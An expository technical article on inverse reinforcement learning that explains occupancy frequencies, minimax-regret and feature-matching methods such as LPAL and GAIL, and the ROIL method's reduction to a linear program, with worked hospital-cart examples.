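# Worst-case regret minimisation in inverse reinforcement learning: why it is conservative on small datasets and how pruning reward candidates relieves this

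## Learning from demonstrations when the reward is unknown

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The usual purpose is imitation. An expert demonstrates a task, and a program, the learner, then has to do it without a written formula for doing it well. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) gives the example of a car merging into heavy freeway traffic. A designer can score the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but a good merge also means keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind. Balancing such aims by hand takes a lot of trial and error, and recordings of real drivers are easier to get.

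Many different reward functions can fit the same demonstrations. A cautious method chooses the behaviour that would lose least under the worst case among these candidates. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method, Robust Offline Imitation Learning, and reported that it "can be quite conservative when the dataset is small". Discarding some of the candidate rewards beforehand improved its performance considerably.

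Suppose a porter steers a delivery cart through a hospital, and the learner sees the porter's choice at two junctions. Each time, one route runs through a crowded, carpeted waiting room and the other through an empty service corridor with a bare floor. The porter takes the corridor both times. The learner has a map of the building and must now steer the cart at every junction, including a third that offers a crowded hall with a bare floor or an empty hall with a carpet. The cart should take the empty hall if the porter was avoiding people, but the crowded hall if the porter was avoiding carpet. The two demonstrations fit both explanations equally well.

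### The decision problem and its occupancy frequencies

Most work on the problem models the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states s (here, where the cart is), a set of actions a, starting probabilities p₀(s), transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward function r(s,a) that assigns a number to each state-action pair. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the cart got there. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner knows or can estimate from data all of these except the reward.

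A policy π is a rule for acting, with π(a|s) the probability of taking action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The return of a policy is the reward it accumulates on average over an endless run, with later rewards counting for less:

ρ(π, r) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

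Return is an awkward function of the policy, because the chance of reaching a late state is a product of the choice probabilities at all the earlier ones. The standard remedy, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives step by step, is a change of variables. The occupancy frequency u(s,a) is the discounted number of times that the policy visits a state-action pair:

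u(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return is then the sum of r(s,a) u(s,a) over all state-action pairs, written r·u, which weights the reward for each pair by how often the policy visits it. The return is linear in both u and r, and the linearity in r matters when the reward is unknown.

Not every list of non-negative numbers is the occupancy frequency of some policy. The visits have to add up. Discounted time in a state equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals, so for every state s′

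Σₐ u(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ p(s′|s,a) u(s,a)

Together with u ≥ 0, these flow constraints are all that is needed. Any u that satisfies them belongs to a policy, and the policy comes from dividing each pair's visits by the total visits to its state:

π(a|s) = u(s,a) / Σ_b u(s,b)

The ratio is undefined in a state with no visits. Grand-Clément lets the policy act at random there, while Doko and colleagues rule the case out by assuming that a run can start in any state.

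In a smaller version of the hospital example, there are two places, a ward and a storeroom, and the cart has two actions, stay and switch, which always work. The cart starts in either place with probability one half, and γ = 0.9. Under a policy that switches in the ward and stays in the storeroom, the cart is in the ward only if it starts there, and only for the first step, so u(ward, switch) = 0.5. For the storeroom, u(storeroom, stay) = 9.5, which satisfies the flow constraint: 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 9.5) = 9.5. The total is 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), and every policy has the same total. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the total is 1, a common convention that changes nothing of substance.

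Because the constraints are linear, the valid occupancy frequencies form a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. Finding the best policy for a known reward then means maximising a linear function over this polytope, which is a linear program that computers can solve efficiently.

### Linear rewards and their scale

If every state-action pair could have its own unrelated reward, a demonstration in one state would carry very little information about the others. Most methods therefore describe each pair by k features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. For the cart, the features might be people passed and metres of carpet crossed. Real applications use more features. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in helicopter flight, where the learner inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features. In matrix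 form, the reward is r = Φw, where Φ has a row for each pair and a column for each feature, and w holds the k weights. The return is then w·(Φᵀu), the weights times the policy's feature totals.

Doko and colleagues also require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1. Doubling a reward doubles every return but does not change the ranking of policies, so the expert's choices cannot reveal the reward's scale. A learner that compares the sizes of losses, however, needs a fixed scale. A policy that loses 1 under the weights w loses 1,000 under the weights 1,000w, so without a limit the worst-case loss is infinite. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, make this point about an earlier worst-case method, which kept each reward value between −1 and 1. They add that nobody knows what bias this limit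 introduces compared with another. The objection applies to any such limit, because changing the shape of the candidate set can change which candidate is worst.

### Why demonstrations never settle the reward

Even with endless demonstrations that showed the expert's action in every state, the learner could not determine the reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises the set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, now usually called the feasible reward set, and that set is large. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. A reward of 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for all other actions also fits the expert's behaviour.

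Potential shaping also produces alternative rewards systematically. It assigns an arbitrary number ψ(s) to each state s and adds γE[ψ(s′)] − ψ(s) to the reward, where s′ is the next state. In the expected discounted return, these additions cancel except for −ψ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and which the policy cannot affect. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy remains optimal.

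Cao and colleagues count how many degrees of freedom in the reward remain once the expert's policy is known. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because its probabilities in each state sum to 1, so n degrees of freedom remain. With 100 states and 4 actions, for example, the policy supplies 300 numbers for 400 unknowns, which leaves 100 free. This count assumes an expert who randomises in a known way, taking better actions more often, so that the frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another. An expert who simply takes the best action reveals less about the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) likewise proves that the policy of a noisy expert of this sort determines the reward up to shaping and changes that leave the expected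 one-step reward alone, whereas an optimal policy determines it only up to any change that preserves which actions are optimal.

Demonstrations from different environments can narrow down the reward when more data from the same environment cannot. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant, again for the randomising expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose the environments when demonstrations are expensive. If the learner has only one small dataset from one environment, the reward is determined only up to shaping and is unconstrained wherever the expert's behaviour never leads, according to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

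Much of this ambiguity is harmless, though. Shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. A constant reward makes every policy equally good, so no policy incurs regret under it. A learner that knew an optimal expert's action in every state, and had to act in the same environment, could copy the expert and be optimal under every reward in the feasible set. The ambiguity matters when the environment changes, which is the case Lazzati and Metelli study, or when the demonstrations leave some states uncovered, as with the cart's third junction.

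### Copying actions or inferring aims

Behaviour cloning uses no rewards. It fits a policy to the demonstrations by supervised learning, with the state as input and the action as output. This can work well near the demonstrated states. The weakness, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, is that the policy's own mistakes, such as a slightly misaligned grasp, lead it to states that no demonstration covers. For this reason, the error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) is quadratic in the number of steps, T. Roughly, a policy that errs with probability ε at each step makes about εT mistakes, and each mistake can spoil up to T further steps, so the loss can grow like εT².

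Unlike cloning, inverse reinforcement learning uses a map of what leads where and assumes that one reward governs all states. This lets a learner apply the porter's preference at a fourth junction that offers the same trade-off as the demonstrated ones, where a table of copied actions has no entry. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's argument that a reward is also more robust to change than a policy, since slightly noisier wheels can make the old policy useless without changing the porter's aims. However, the learner needs a decent model of the environment and some way of acting while several rewards are still possible.

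### Two benchmarks for regret

Regret is the return that a policy gives up, under a particular reward, compared with a benchmark. Researchers use two benchmarks. Writing uₑ for the expert's occupancy frequency and u for the learner's:

- regret against the expert is r·uₑ − r·u
- regret against the best policy is the maximum of r·v over all valid occupancy frequencies v, minus r·u

Doko and colleagues measure regret against the expert, while Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study how to question users about their rewards and measure regret against the best policy. Under a reward r, the two regrets differ by how far the expert falls short of the best policy, so they are equal whenever the expert is optimal for r.

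For other rewards they can differ widely. In the two-place hospital, suppose the expert heads for the storeroom and a candidate reward gives 1 for each step in the ward and 0 for each step in the storeroom. The expert's return is 0.5, while the best policy goes to the ward and stays there, for a return of 9.5. A learner that copies the expert has a regret of 0 against the expert and 9 against the best policy. A learner that heads for the ward has a regret of −9 against the expert, so it does better than the expert. The choice of benchmark therefore matters most for rewards under which the expert does much worse than the best policy.

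### Least regret or highest guaranteed return

When several candidate rewards remain, a policy has a regret under each one, measured against the best policy for that reward. Its worst-case regret is the largest of these, and the minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest worst-case regret. Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game in which a decision maker picks a policy and an adversary then picks the candidate reward that maximises that policy's regret. If the minimax-regret policy has a worst-case regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever candidate is true.

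An older rule, maximin, ignores benchmarks and picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. The two rules can disagree sharply even for a single decision between two actions. Here regret is against the better action under the same reward:

| Action | Return under reward A | Return under reward B | Lowest return | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
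| Bold | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Maximin picks the cautious action, giving up 9 under A to secure 1 under B, while minimax regret picks the bold action. If the learner may randomise, it minimises its largest regret by taking the bold action 90% of the time, which lowers that regret to 0.9. Maximin still recommends the cautious action every time. Regan and Boutilier prefer regret because it penalises a policy under a given reward only if another policy would have done better under that same reward.

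Worst-case regret minimisation has another advantage for inverse reinforcement learning, because adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its choice. If we add 5 to both returns under B, the regrets stay the same, but the lowest returns become 5 for the bold action and 1 for the cautious one. If maximin must choose one of the two actions, it now switches to the bold one. No demonstration could justify this switch, since an expert would behave the same way with or without the added constant.

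Oddly, an action's regret depends on which other actions are available. Suppose the original table gains a third action, with a return of −5 under A and 12 under B. The largest regrets are now 12 for bold, 11 for cautious and 15 for the new action. If the learner can't randomise, adding this action makes it switch from bold to cautious, even though it doesn't take the new action.

Minimising worst-case regret also doesn't eliminate hedging. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where one candidate reward gives 1 per step for the first action only and the other gives 1 per step for the second action only. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin at every step achieves both the highest guaranteed return and the smallest worst-case regret. With γ = 0.9, this policy has an expected return of 5 under either reward, while the best policy for each reward has a return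 of 10. The cart's third junction presents the same problem if the two explanations of the porter's behaviour have equal stakes.

The maximin rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. Regan and Boutilier credit minimax regret to Leonard Savage, though they note that he suggested it without endorsing it.

### On-policy and off-policy demonstrations

Demonstrations are on-policy if their states occur as often as they do when the expert carries out the task, and off-policy if something else determined which states appear. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch in states covariate shift. The expert chooses the actions in both cases, although elsewhere in reinforcement learning "off-policy" often means that a different policy chose the actions as well.

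Real data are off-policy for ordinary reasons. Doko and colleagues point out that an expert who is teaching may concentrate on the hardest parts of the task, and that demonstrations may be disconnected examples, each pairing a state with the right action for it. The expert may also have started from different states than the learner will. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, add causes unrelated to teaching, such as incomplete trajectories or cameras that record at different rates in different rooms.

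In the two-place hospital, the expert's true occupancy is 0.5 in the ward and 9.5 in the storeroom. A porter training a novice might demonstrate the right action once in each place. A policy cloned from these two examples would be perfect, but an occupancy estimate that weights them equally puts 5 in each place, which is ten times the true value for the ward. LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning) relies on this kind of estimate, because it looks for a policy whose feature totals match the expert's estimated totals. In its basic form, ROIL uses the demonstrations only to identify the expert's action in each demonstrated state.

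## Matching the expert's estimated behaviour, and how small samples mislead it

LPAL belongs to a family of methods that look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret against the expert. None of these methods has access to the expert's true occupancy frequency uₑ, so they use the estimate û instead. The learner solves

min over u of max over r of (r·û − r·u)

where u ranges over the valid occupancy frequencies and r over the allowed rewards.

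### The worst reward gap is the largest feature mismatch

With rewards of the form r = Φw, the gap between the two returns is w·d, where d = Φᵀ(û − u) is the vector of differences between the expert's estimated feature totals and the learner's. Suppose there are three features and d = (3, −5, 1). If the absolute values of the weights may sum to at most 1, the worst weights are (0, −1, 0), which give a gap of 5. Moving weight to another feature would shrink the gap, because the other differences are smaller in absolute value.

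The same reasoning works for any d, so the largest gap equals the largest absolute entry of d. Mathematicians call that entry the L∞ norm of d and call the sum of absolute values the L1 norm. The L∞ norm is "dual" to the L1 norm because it is the largest value that w·d can take when the L1 norm of w is at most 1. Doko and colleagues use this duality to rewrite the problem:

min over u of max over w of w·Φᵀ(û − u) = min over u of ‖Φᵀ(û − u)‖∞

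The right-hand side contains no reward, so finding a policy that is safe under every reward amounts to finding one whose feature totals are close to the expert's. A linear program can do this. There is always a worst-case reward that puts all its weight on a single feature. For the delivery cart, that feature might be carpet.

A different limit on the weights gives a different measure of mismatch, and the main methods differ largely in the limit they choose.

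### From matching the expert to beating it

The scheme comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Its algorithm limits the sum of the squared weights, which makes the worst gap equal to the Euclidean distance between the expert's feature totals and the learner's. It starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin is small. Picking one of the collected policies at random at the start of each run, with suitable probabilities, gives average feature totals close to the expert's.

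The weights the learner finds need not be the expert's. The guarantee depends only on the feature totals, since two policies with nearly equal totals have nearly equal returns under any allowed weights. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many cars as possible. The learner's driving was qualitatively similar in all five. In the car-hitting style, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the demonstrator and 0.133 for the learner.

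A learner that matches a poor expert will also perform poorly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observed that the guarantee makes the learner do almost as well as the expert but also "almost as badly". They treated the problem as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a policy and the environment picks the reward weights. The weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The learner can then do worse than the expert only if it falls short on some feature, and if it exceeds the expert on every feature, it does better under every allowed reward.

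Their algorithm plays this game repeatedly, raising the weight of features on which the latest policy did worse than the expert. The number of rounds grows with ln k for k features, compared with k ln k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis. The algorithm also works without demonstrations if the expert's totals are set to zero, which turns the objective into the maximin rule.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) replaced the repeated rounds with a single linear program, LPAL. Its variables are the occupancy frequency u and a number B. It maximises B, subject to the flow constraints on u and the requirement that the learner's total on every feature exceed the expert's estimated total by at least B. LPAL produces an ordinary policy instead of a lottery over policies. On a 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 features, it took 11 seconds to come within 5% of the expert's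 return, while the fastest version of the game-playing algorithm took 1,128 seconds.

LPAL ran faster than the game-playing algorithm but improved less on a poor expert. In a driving test, Syed and colleagues used an expert ideal for speed but mediocre at avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Under randomly drawn weights, the expert's average return was 8.25, LPAL's was 8.84 and the game-playing algorithm's was 9.83. Syed and colleagues suggest that LPAL chooses badly among the policies that beat the expert.

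Doko and colleagues let the weights in LPAL be negative, which restores matching in both directions. The original program also matches in both directions if the designer adds the negative of every feature to the list. From here on, LPAL means this two-sided version.

### Matching without hand-made features

All these methods depend on the features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, note that if no allowed reward explains the expert's behaviour, a policy can do as well as the expert under every allowed reward without imitating the expert. They therefore considered rewards that can take any value for each state-action pair. They proved that, with no other restriction, inferring a reward and then optimising for it yields a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy frequency.

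Exact matching is a bad idea with finite data, as Ho and Ermon warn. In a large environment, most entries of û are zero because the dataset lacks those state-action pairs, and an exact match would forbid the learner from visiting them. Their method, GAIL, instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the learner's occupancy frequencies, which is zero when they are identical and grows smoothly as they separate. A neural network learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, while the learner adjusts its policy to make them harder to distinguish. An optional term rewards randomness in the policy.

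| Method | Allowed rewards | What the learner minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | squared weights sum to at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature totals |
| Syed and Schapire; original LPAL | non-negative weights that sum to 1 | largest shortfall on any feature |
| LPAL as Doko and colleagues use it | absolute weights sum to at most 1 | largest difference on any feature, in either direction |
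| GAIL | any positive reward for each pair, with a penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy frequencies |

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks, using recordings of about 50 state-action pairs each. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however many recordings it had. It equalled the expert on the humanoid task at every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On a four-legged walker, both feature-matching methods did worse than random actions, which supports the complaint about features. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, a simple reaching movement.

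Occupancy matching remains in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates GAIL as occupancy matching for settings with several agents. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data With Partial Coverage*, Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021) supplement the demonstrations with recordings of a policy that may be much worse than the expert's. Their method needs very few expert examples, provided the recordings cover the states and actions the expert visits.

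### Counting the expert's visits

The estimate û comes from a discounted count. Each time a state-action pair appears in the demonstrations at time step t, it adds γᵗ to that pair's score:

û(s,a) = c · Σ γᵗ, summed over the appearances of (s,a)

The constant c makes the entries sum to 1/(1 − γ), as they do for a real policy. Isolated examples have no time steps, so they count equally. Researchers often skip û and average the feature totals of the recorded runs directly.

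Short recordings distort the estimate of how often the expert visits each place. In the two-place hospital, an expert who starts in the ward spends one step there and the rest of the run in the storeroom, which gives discounted visits of 1 and 9. If the recording stops after three steps, the discounted visits are 1 for the ward and 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 for the storeroom. Scaling them to sum to 10 gives 3.7 and 6.3 instead of 1 and 9. Abbeel and Ng average the truncated totals without rescaling, and they show how long a recording must be to keep the truncation error small. With γ = 0.9 and features between 0 and 1, 44 steps keep the error below 0.1.

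The other source of error is chance. Let e be the largest difference between the expert's true feature totals and the estimated ones. The learner could choose the expert's own policy, which misses the estimate by e, so the policy LPAL chooses misses it by at most e. Its totals are therefore within 2e of the expert's true totals, and its regret against the expert is at most 2e under every allowed reward.

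With m independent, complete runs by the expert, e shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Abbeel and Ng derive this from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded random numbers strays from its mean. To come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, they show that it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

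Syed and Schapire's bound has no leading factor of k, but it requires a smaller ε. They believed the improvement also applied to the older algorithm.

These bounds are very pessimistic because they have to cover the least favourable environment and expert. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99. Their formula requires about 100,000 runs to come within a tenth of the largest possible return with 95% probability, and Syed and Schapire's requires about 14,000. In the experiment, a few runs were enough to approach the expert's performance, far fewer than cloning needed. The bounds are therefore a poor guide to how much data a particular task needs.

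*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a rate of 1/m for a version of the scheme that rewards randomness in the policy. This rate applies to the squared error in the reward weights, and to a measure of how much the learner's runs differ from the expert's beyond what the choice of features makes unavoidable. The improvement comes from squaring an error of order 1/√m, since the estimated feature totals still approach the true ones at that older rate. The proof also assumes independent runs by the expert, so it does not cover data in which something else determined which states appear.

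### A failure with every state demonstrated

In an example with two states and γ = 0.9, a run starts in state 1 with probability 0.9 and in state 2 with probability 0.1. In state 1, action a1 keeps the agent there and action a2 moves it to state 2, which has a single action and no exit. The expert always plays a1 in state 1, so its discounted visits are 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 to state 1 and 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 to state 2.

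The learner now receives one example from each state. As in the two-place hospital, cloning would copy the expert perfectly, but the visit count is 5 for each state:

| | State 1, a1 | State 1, a2 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's true occupancy uₑ | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate û | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LPAL's policy | 5 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

No policy has the occupancy in the middle row. If the learner takes a1 on 5 visits to state 1, the flow constraint requires 0.9 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.4 visits to that state in total, so the remaining 0.4 must go to a2. LPAL, with a separate feature for each pair, returns this solution. Its largest mismatch with û is 0.4, whereas the expert's policy has a mismatch of 4 and so is ten times worse by this measure.

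The resulting policy plays a1 with probability 5/5.4, or about 0.926. This small difference from the expert compounds because the learner makes the same random choice at every step and cannot return once it has left. If the true reward is 1 for playing a1 in state 1 and 0 otherwise, the expert earns 9 and the learner earns 5. GAIL's objective without the randomness term gives almost the same result, with a1 played about 93% of the time and 5.2 visits. Both methods send the learner to state 2 to fill in visits that the expert never made.

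Even a thousand examples from each state would still give estimates of 5 and 5, because the error comes from how the states were chosen. With complete runs by the expert, the error shrinks as the number of runs grows. A run that starts in state 1 contributes 10 discounted visits to that state and a run that starts in state 2 contributes none, so the estimate for state 1 is ten times the share of runs that start there. With m runs, the standard deviation of this estimate is 3/√m, which is about 0.95 for 10 runs and 0.3 for 100.

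Even so, a small sample of complete runs can mislead the learner. In about 7% of datasets with ten runs, seven or fewer start in state 1. When exactly seven do, LPAL's target is 7 visits to state 1 instead of 9, so it plays a2 nearly 3% of the time, although the expert played a1 at every recorded visit to state 1. A single run has a one in ten chance of starting in state 2, in which case LPAL learns to leave state 1 at once.

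Doko and colleagues state the general proposition that LPAL and GAIL may fail to recover the expert's policy even when the demonstrations cover every state. ROIL always recovers it in that case. Their example to prove the proposition contains a slip, since the formula for the expert's occupancy turns negative when one of the transition probabilities is small. The two-state case above proves the same point for LPAL, and for GAIL without the randomness term. The proposition is only that failure is possible, and Doko and colleagues concede that full coverage with the wrong frequencies is uncommon. But the underlying error can also arise without full coverage, whenever a teacher demonstrates some states more often than they occur in the task.

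### What the state frequencies reveal

When the demonstrations are on-policy, the frequencies that caused this problem become useful evidence. An expert's earlier choices determine which states it reaches, so the states in a dataset give information about unrecorded choices.

In another example from Doko and colleagues, a run starts in a state with two exits. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 per step, the other to a bad state with a reward of −1 per step, and a run never leaves either state once it gets there. The expert takes the exit to the good state. Suppose the learner has many examples from the good state and none from the start. With γ = 0.9, û assigns all 10 discounted visits to the good state. A policy can achieve at most 9 there, by going to it immediately, so LPAL chooses the correct exit even though no example shows the expert taking it.

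This inference is sound only if the good state dominates the data because the expert went there. If a teacher had chosen to demonstrate that state, the same dataset would contain no information about the exit. In Doko and colleagues' experiments, LPAL did very well on-policy, where more data improved û. It did poorly off-policy, where more data did not necessarily improve û. A learner that uses only the demonstrated actions avoids the off-policy error, but it has no basis for choosing between the exits at the start state of this example.

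## Minimising regret against every expert the data allow

ROIL replaces the estimate û with a set of possible experts, because it treats the expert's behaviour outside the demonstrated states as unknown. Doko and colleagues assume the learner has the transition and starting probabilities, the features of every state-action pair and a dataset D of demonstrated pairs. The pairs can come from complete runs, fragments or isolated examples, because the method ignores how often and at what time step each pair appears.

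Let Π(D) be the set of consistent policies, which take the demonstrated action in every demonstrated state. ROIL solves

min over π in Π(D) of max over πₑ in Π(D) of max over r of ( ρ(πₑ, r) − ρ(π, r) )

where the rewards are r = Φw and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

Under any given reward, the learner's regret is largest against the expert with the highest return among those consistent with the data. This imagined expert takes the demonstrated action in every state that has one and does whatever is best for that reward everywhere else. ROIL therefore measures regret against the best policy consistent with the data. With an empty dataset, every policy is consistent, so the objective is worst-case regret against the best policy, as Regan and Boutilier define it. Once the dataset covers every state, the benchmark is the real expert's policy.

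The real expert is one of the consistent policies, so the ROIL policy's return is at most t* below the expert's under every allowed reward, where t* is the smallest worst-case regret that a consistent policy can achieve. The learner can compute t* from its inputs. LPAL's corresponding bound, 2e, depends on the expert's true feature totals, which are unavailable to the learner.

The demonstrations narrow the set of policies but not the set of rewards. Even if the porter avoids carpet at forty junctions, basic ROIL still allows a reward that favours carpet at the forty-first. However, the method doesn't have to assume that the expert is any good.

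### The reduction to a linear program

A consistent policy never visits a state-action pair that contradicts a demonstration. Let c(s,a) be 1 if the dataset contains state s but never with action a, and 0 otherwise. Visits can't be negative, so a single equation rules out every contradiction:

Σ c(s,a) u(s,a) = 0, summed over all state-action pairs

Doko and colleagues write Υ for the set of valid occupancy frequencies that satisfy this equation. Their Lemma 1 states that Υ contains exactly the occupancy frequencies of the consistent policies. A consistent policy never takes a contradicting action, so its sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero, every contradicting pair has zero visits. Every state has some visits because a run can start anywhere, so we can recover the policy by dividing each pair's visits by the visits to its state. This policy takes the contradicting actions with probability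 0 and the demonstrated action with probability 1.

The problem becomes

min over u in Υ of max over w of max over v in Υ of (v − u)·Φw

where v is the imagined expert's occupancy frequency. The adversary now chooses both v and w, and the objective multiplies them together. Maximising such a product is hard in general, and Doko and colleagues remark that a reduction to a linear program may seem surprising.

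The reduction works because, for a fixed learner, the largest regret over all the imagined experts is convex in w. Regret against a single imagined expert is linear in w, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. The value of a convex function at an average of several weight vectors never exceeds the average of its values at those vectors. Every allowed w is an average of corners of the allowed set, so no w can be worse for the learner than the worst corner. If the only constraint is that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, there are only 2k corners for k features, each with a weight of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on all the others.

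For each corner, the learner computes

b(w) = max over v in Υ of v·Φw

which is the return of the best consistent policy under that reward. This means solving an ordinary decision process in which each demonstrated state offers only the demonstrated action. The answer doesn't depend on the learner's own policy, so the learner needs to solve each of these processes only once. One linear program in u and a number t then finishes the job:

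minimise t, subject to
t ≥ b(w) − u·Φw for each of the 2k corners w
u in Υ

Proposition 1 states that, at the solution, t equals the worst-case regret t*, and the policy obtained from u by the usual division solves the original problem.

With 1,600 states, four actions and ten features, the learner solves 20 decision processes and then a program with 6,401 unknowns, 1,601 equations and 20 regret constraints. Adding demonstrations does not make the program larger.

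The learner can also ignore the history of the run without increasing its regret. Xu (2009) explains in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* that for every policy that uses the history, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupancy frequency, and hence the same regret under every reward.

### The program for the two-place hospital

Suppose the learner sees the porter stay in the storeroom but sees no example from the ward. As before, a run starts in either place with probability one half, and γ = 0.9. There are two features, one counting steps in the ward and the other counting steps in the storeroom. Let x be the learner's discounted visits to the ward, so that its visits to the storeroom are 10 − x. The four corners give:

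| Reward | Best consistent choice in the ward | b(w) | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per step in the ward | always stay | 5 | t ≥ 5 − x |
| −1 per step in the ward | always switch | −0.5 | t ≥ x − 0.5 |
| 1 per step in the storeroom | always switch | 9.5 | t ≥ x − 0.5 |
| −1 per step in the storeroom | always stay | −5 | t ≥ 5 − x |

The smallest possible t is 2.25, at x = 2.75. The cart stays on 2.5 of those 2.75 visits and switches on the other 0.25, so it switches with probability 1/11 at each step in the ward.

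The ROIL policy looks lopsided for a hedge between staying and switching because it has the same occupancy frequency as a cart that tosses a coin once, at the start of the run, and then either always stays or always switches in the ward. A cart that tossed a fair coin at every step would soon leave the ward for good. It would make only 0.91 visits there, and its worst-case regret would be 4.09.

If the porter in fact always switches and the true reward is 1 per step in the storeroom, the porter earns 9.5 and the cart earns 7.25, so the cart loses the full 2.25.

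### Recovering the expert from full coverage

One example from the ward would remove the uncertainty in this case. More generally, by Proposition 4, if the dataset includes every state, the expert's occupancy frequency uₑ is the unique solution of ROIL's linear program.

When every state has a demonstrated action, the expert's policy is the only one that takes the demonstrated action everywhere, so Υ contains only uₑ by Lemma 1. The learner and the adversary must then choose u = v = uₑ, which makes the regret 0 under every reward. The worst-case regret cannot be lower than 0, because the imagined expert can always behave exactly as the learner does.

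This argument does not depend on how often each state appears. In the earlier two-state example, LPAL learned to leave state 1. ROIL's extra equation forbids action a2 in that state, and the flow constraints then force the correct visit counts, 9 for state 1 and 1 for state 2.

Behaviour cloning also succeeds when the data are complete, so the guarantee fixes a defect of occupancy matching but gives no reason to prefer ROIL to cloning in that case. The guarantee is also only of convergence to the expert's policy. On a conference poster, Doko and colleagues describe it as guaranteed convergence to the optimal policy, which is true only if the expert is optimal.

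Complete data can also require many examples. If each example comes from a state drawn uniformly at random, covering 1,600 states takes about 12,700 examples on average. Covering them with recordings of an expert who rarely enters some states would take even more.

### The centre of the consistent policies

Each feature gives two of the 2k constraints. When the weight on a feature is 1, b(w) is H, the highest total that any consistent policy can reach on that feature. When the weight is −1, b(w) is −L, where L is the lowest such total. If the learner's own total is f, the two constraints are t ≥ H − f and t ≥ f − L. ROIL therefore computes the range of each feature total among consistent policies, then looks for a consistent policy near the middle of every range. The worst-case regret is at least half the widest range. In the hospital example, visits to the ward range from 0.5 to 5, so the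 worst-case regret is at least 2.25.

Doko and colleagues describe the answer as a Chebyshev centre, the point whose distance to the farthest point of a set is as small as possible. By the same duality as in LPAL, the ROIL problem is

min over u in Υ of max over v in Υ of ‖Φᵀ(v − u)‖∞

LPAL measures the same distance to the single target û, while ROIL measures it to the farthest consistent expert. With two features, each policy is a point on a plane, with its feature totals as coordinates, and the consistent policies fill a polygon. The smallest axis-aligned square containing the polygon has a half-width of t* if it can be centred on a consistent policy.

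Proposition 2 states that a solution of this distance problem also solves ROIL. In the published formula, u ranges over all valid occupancy frequencies, although the original objective allows the learner only consistent ones. This looks like a misprint, but the two versions can give different answers.

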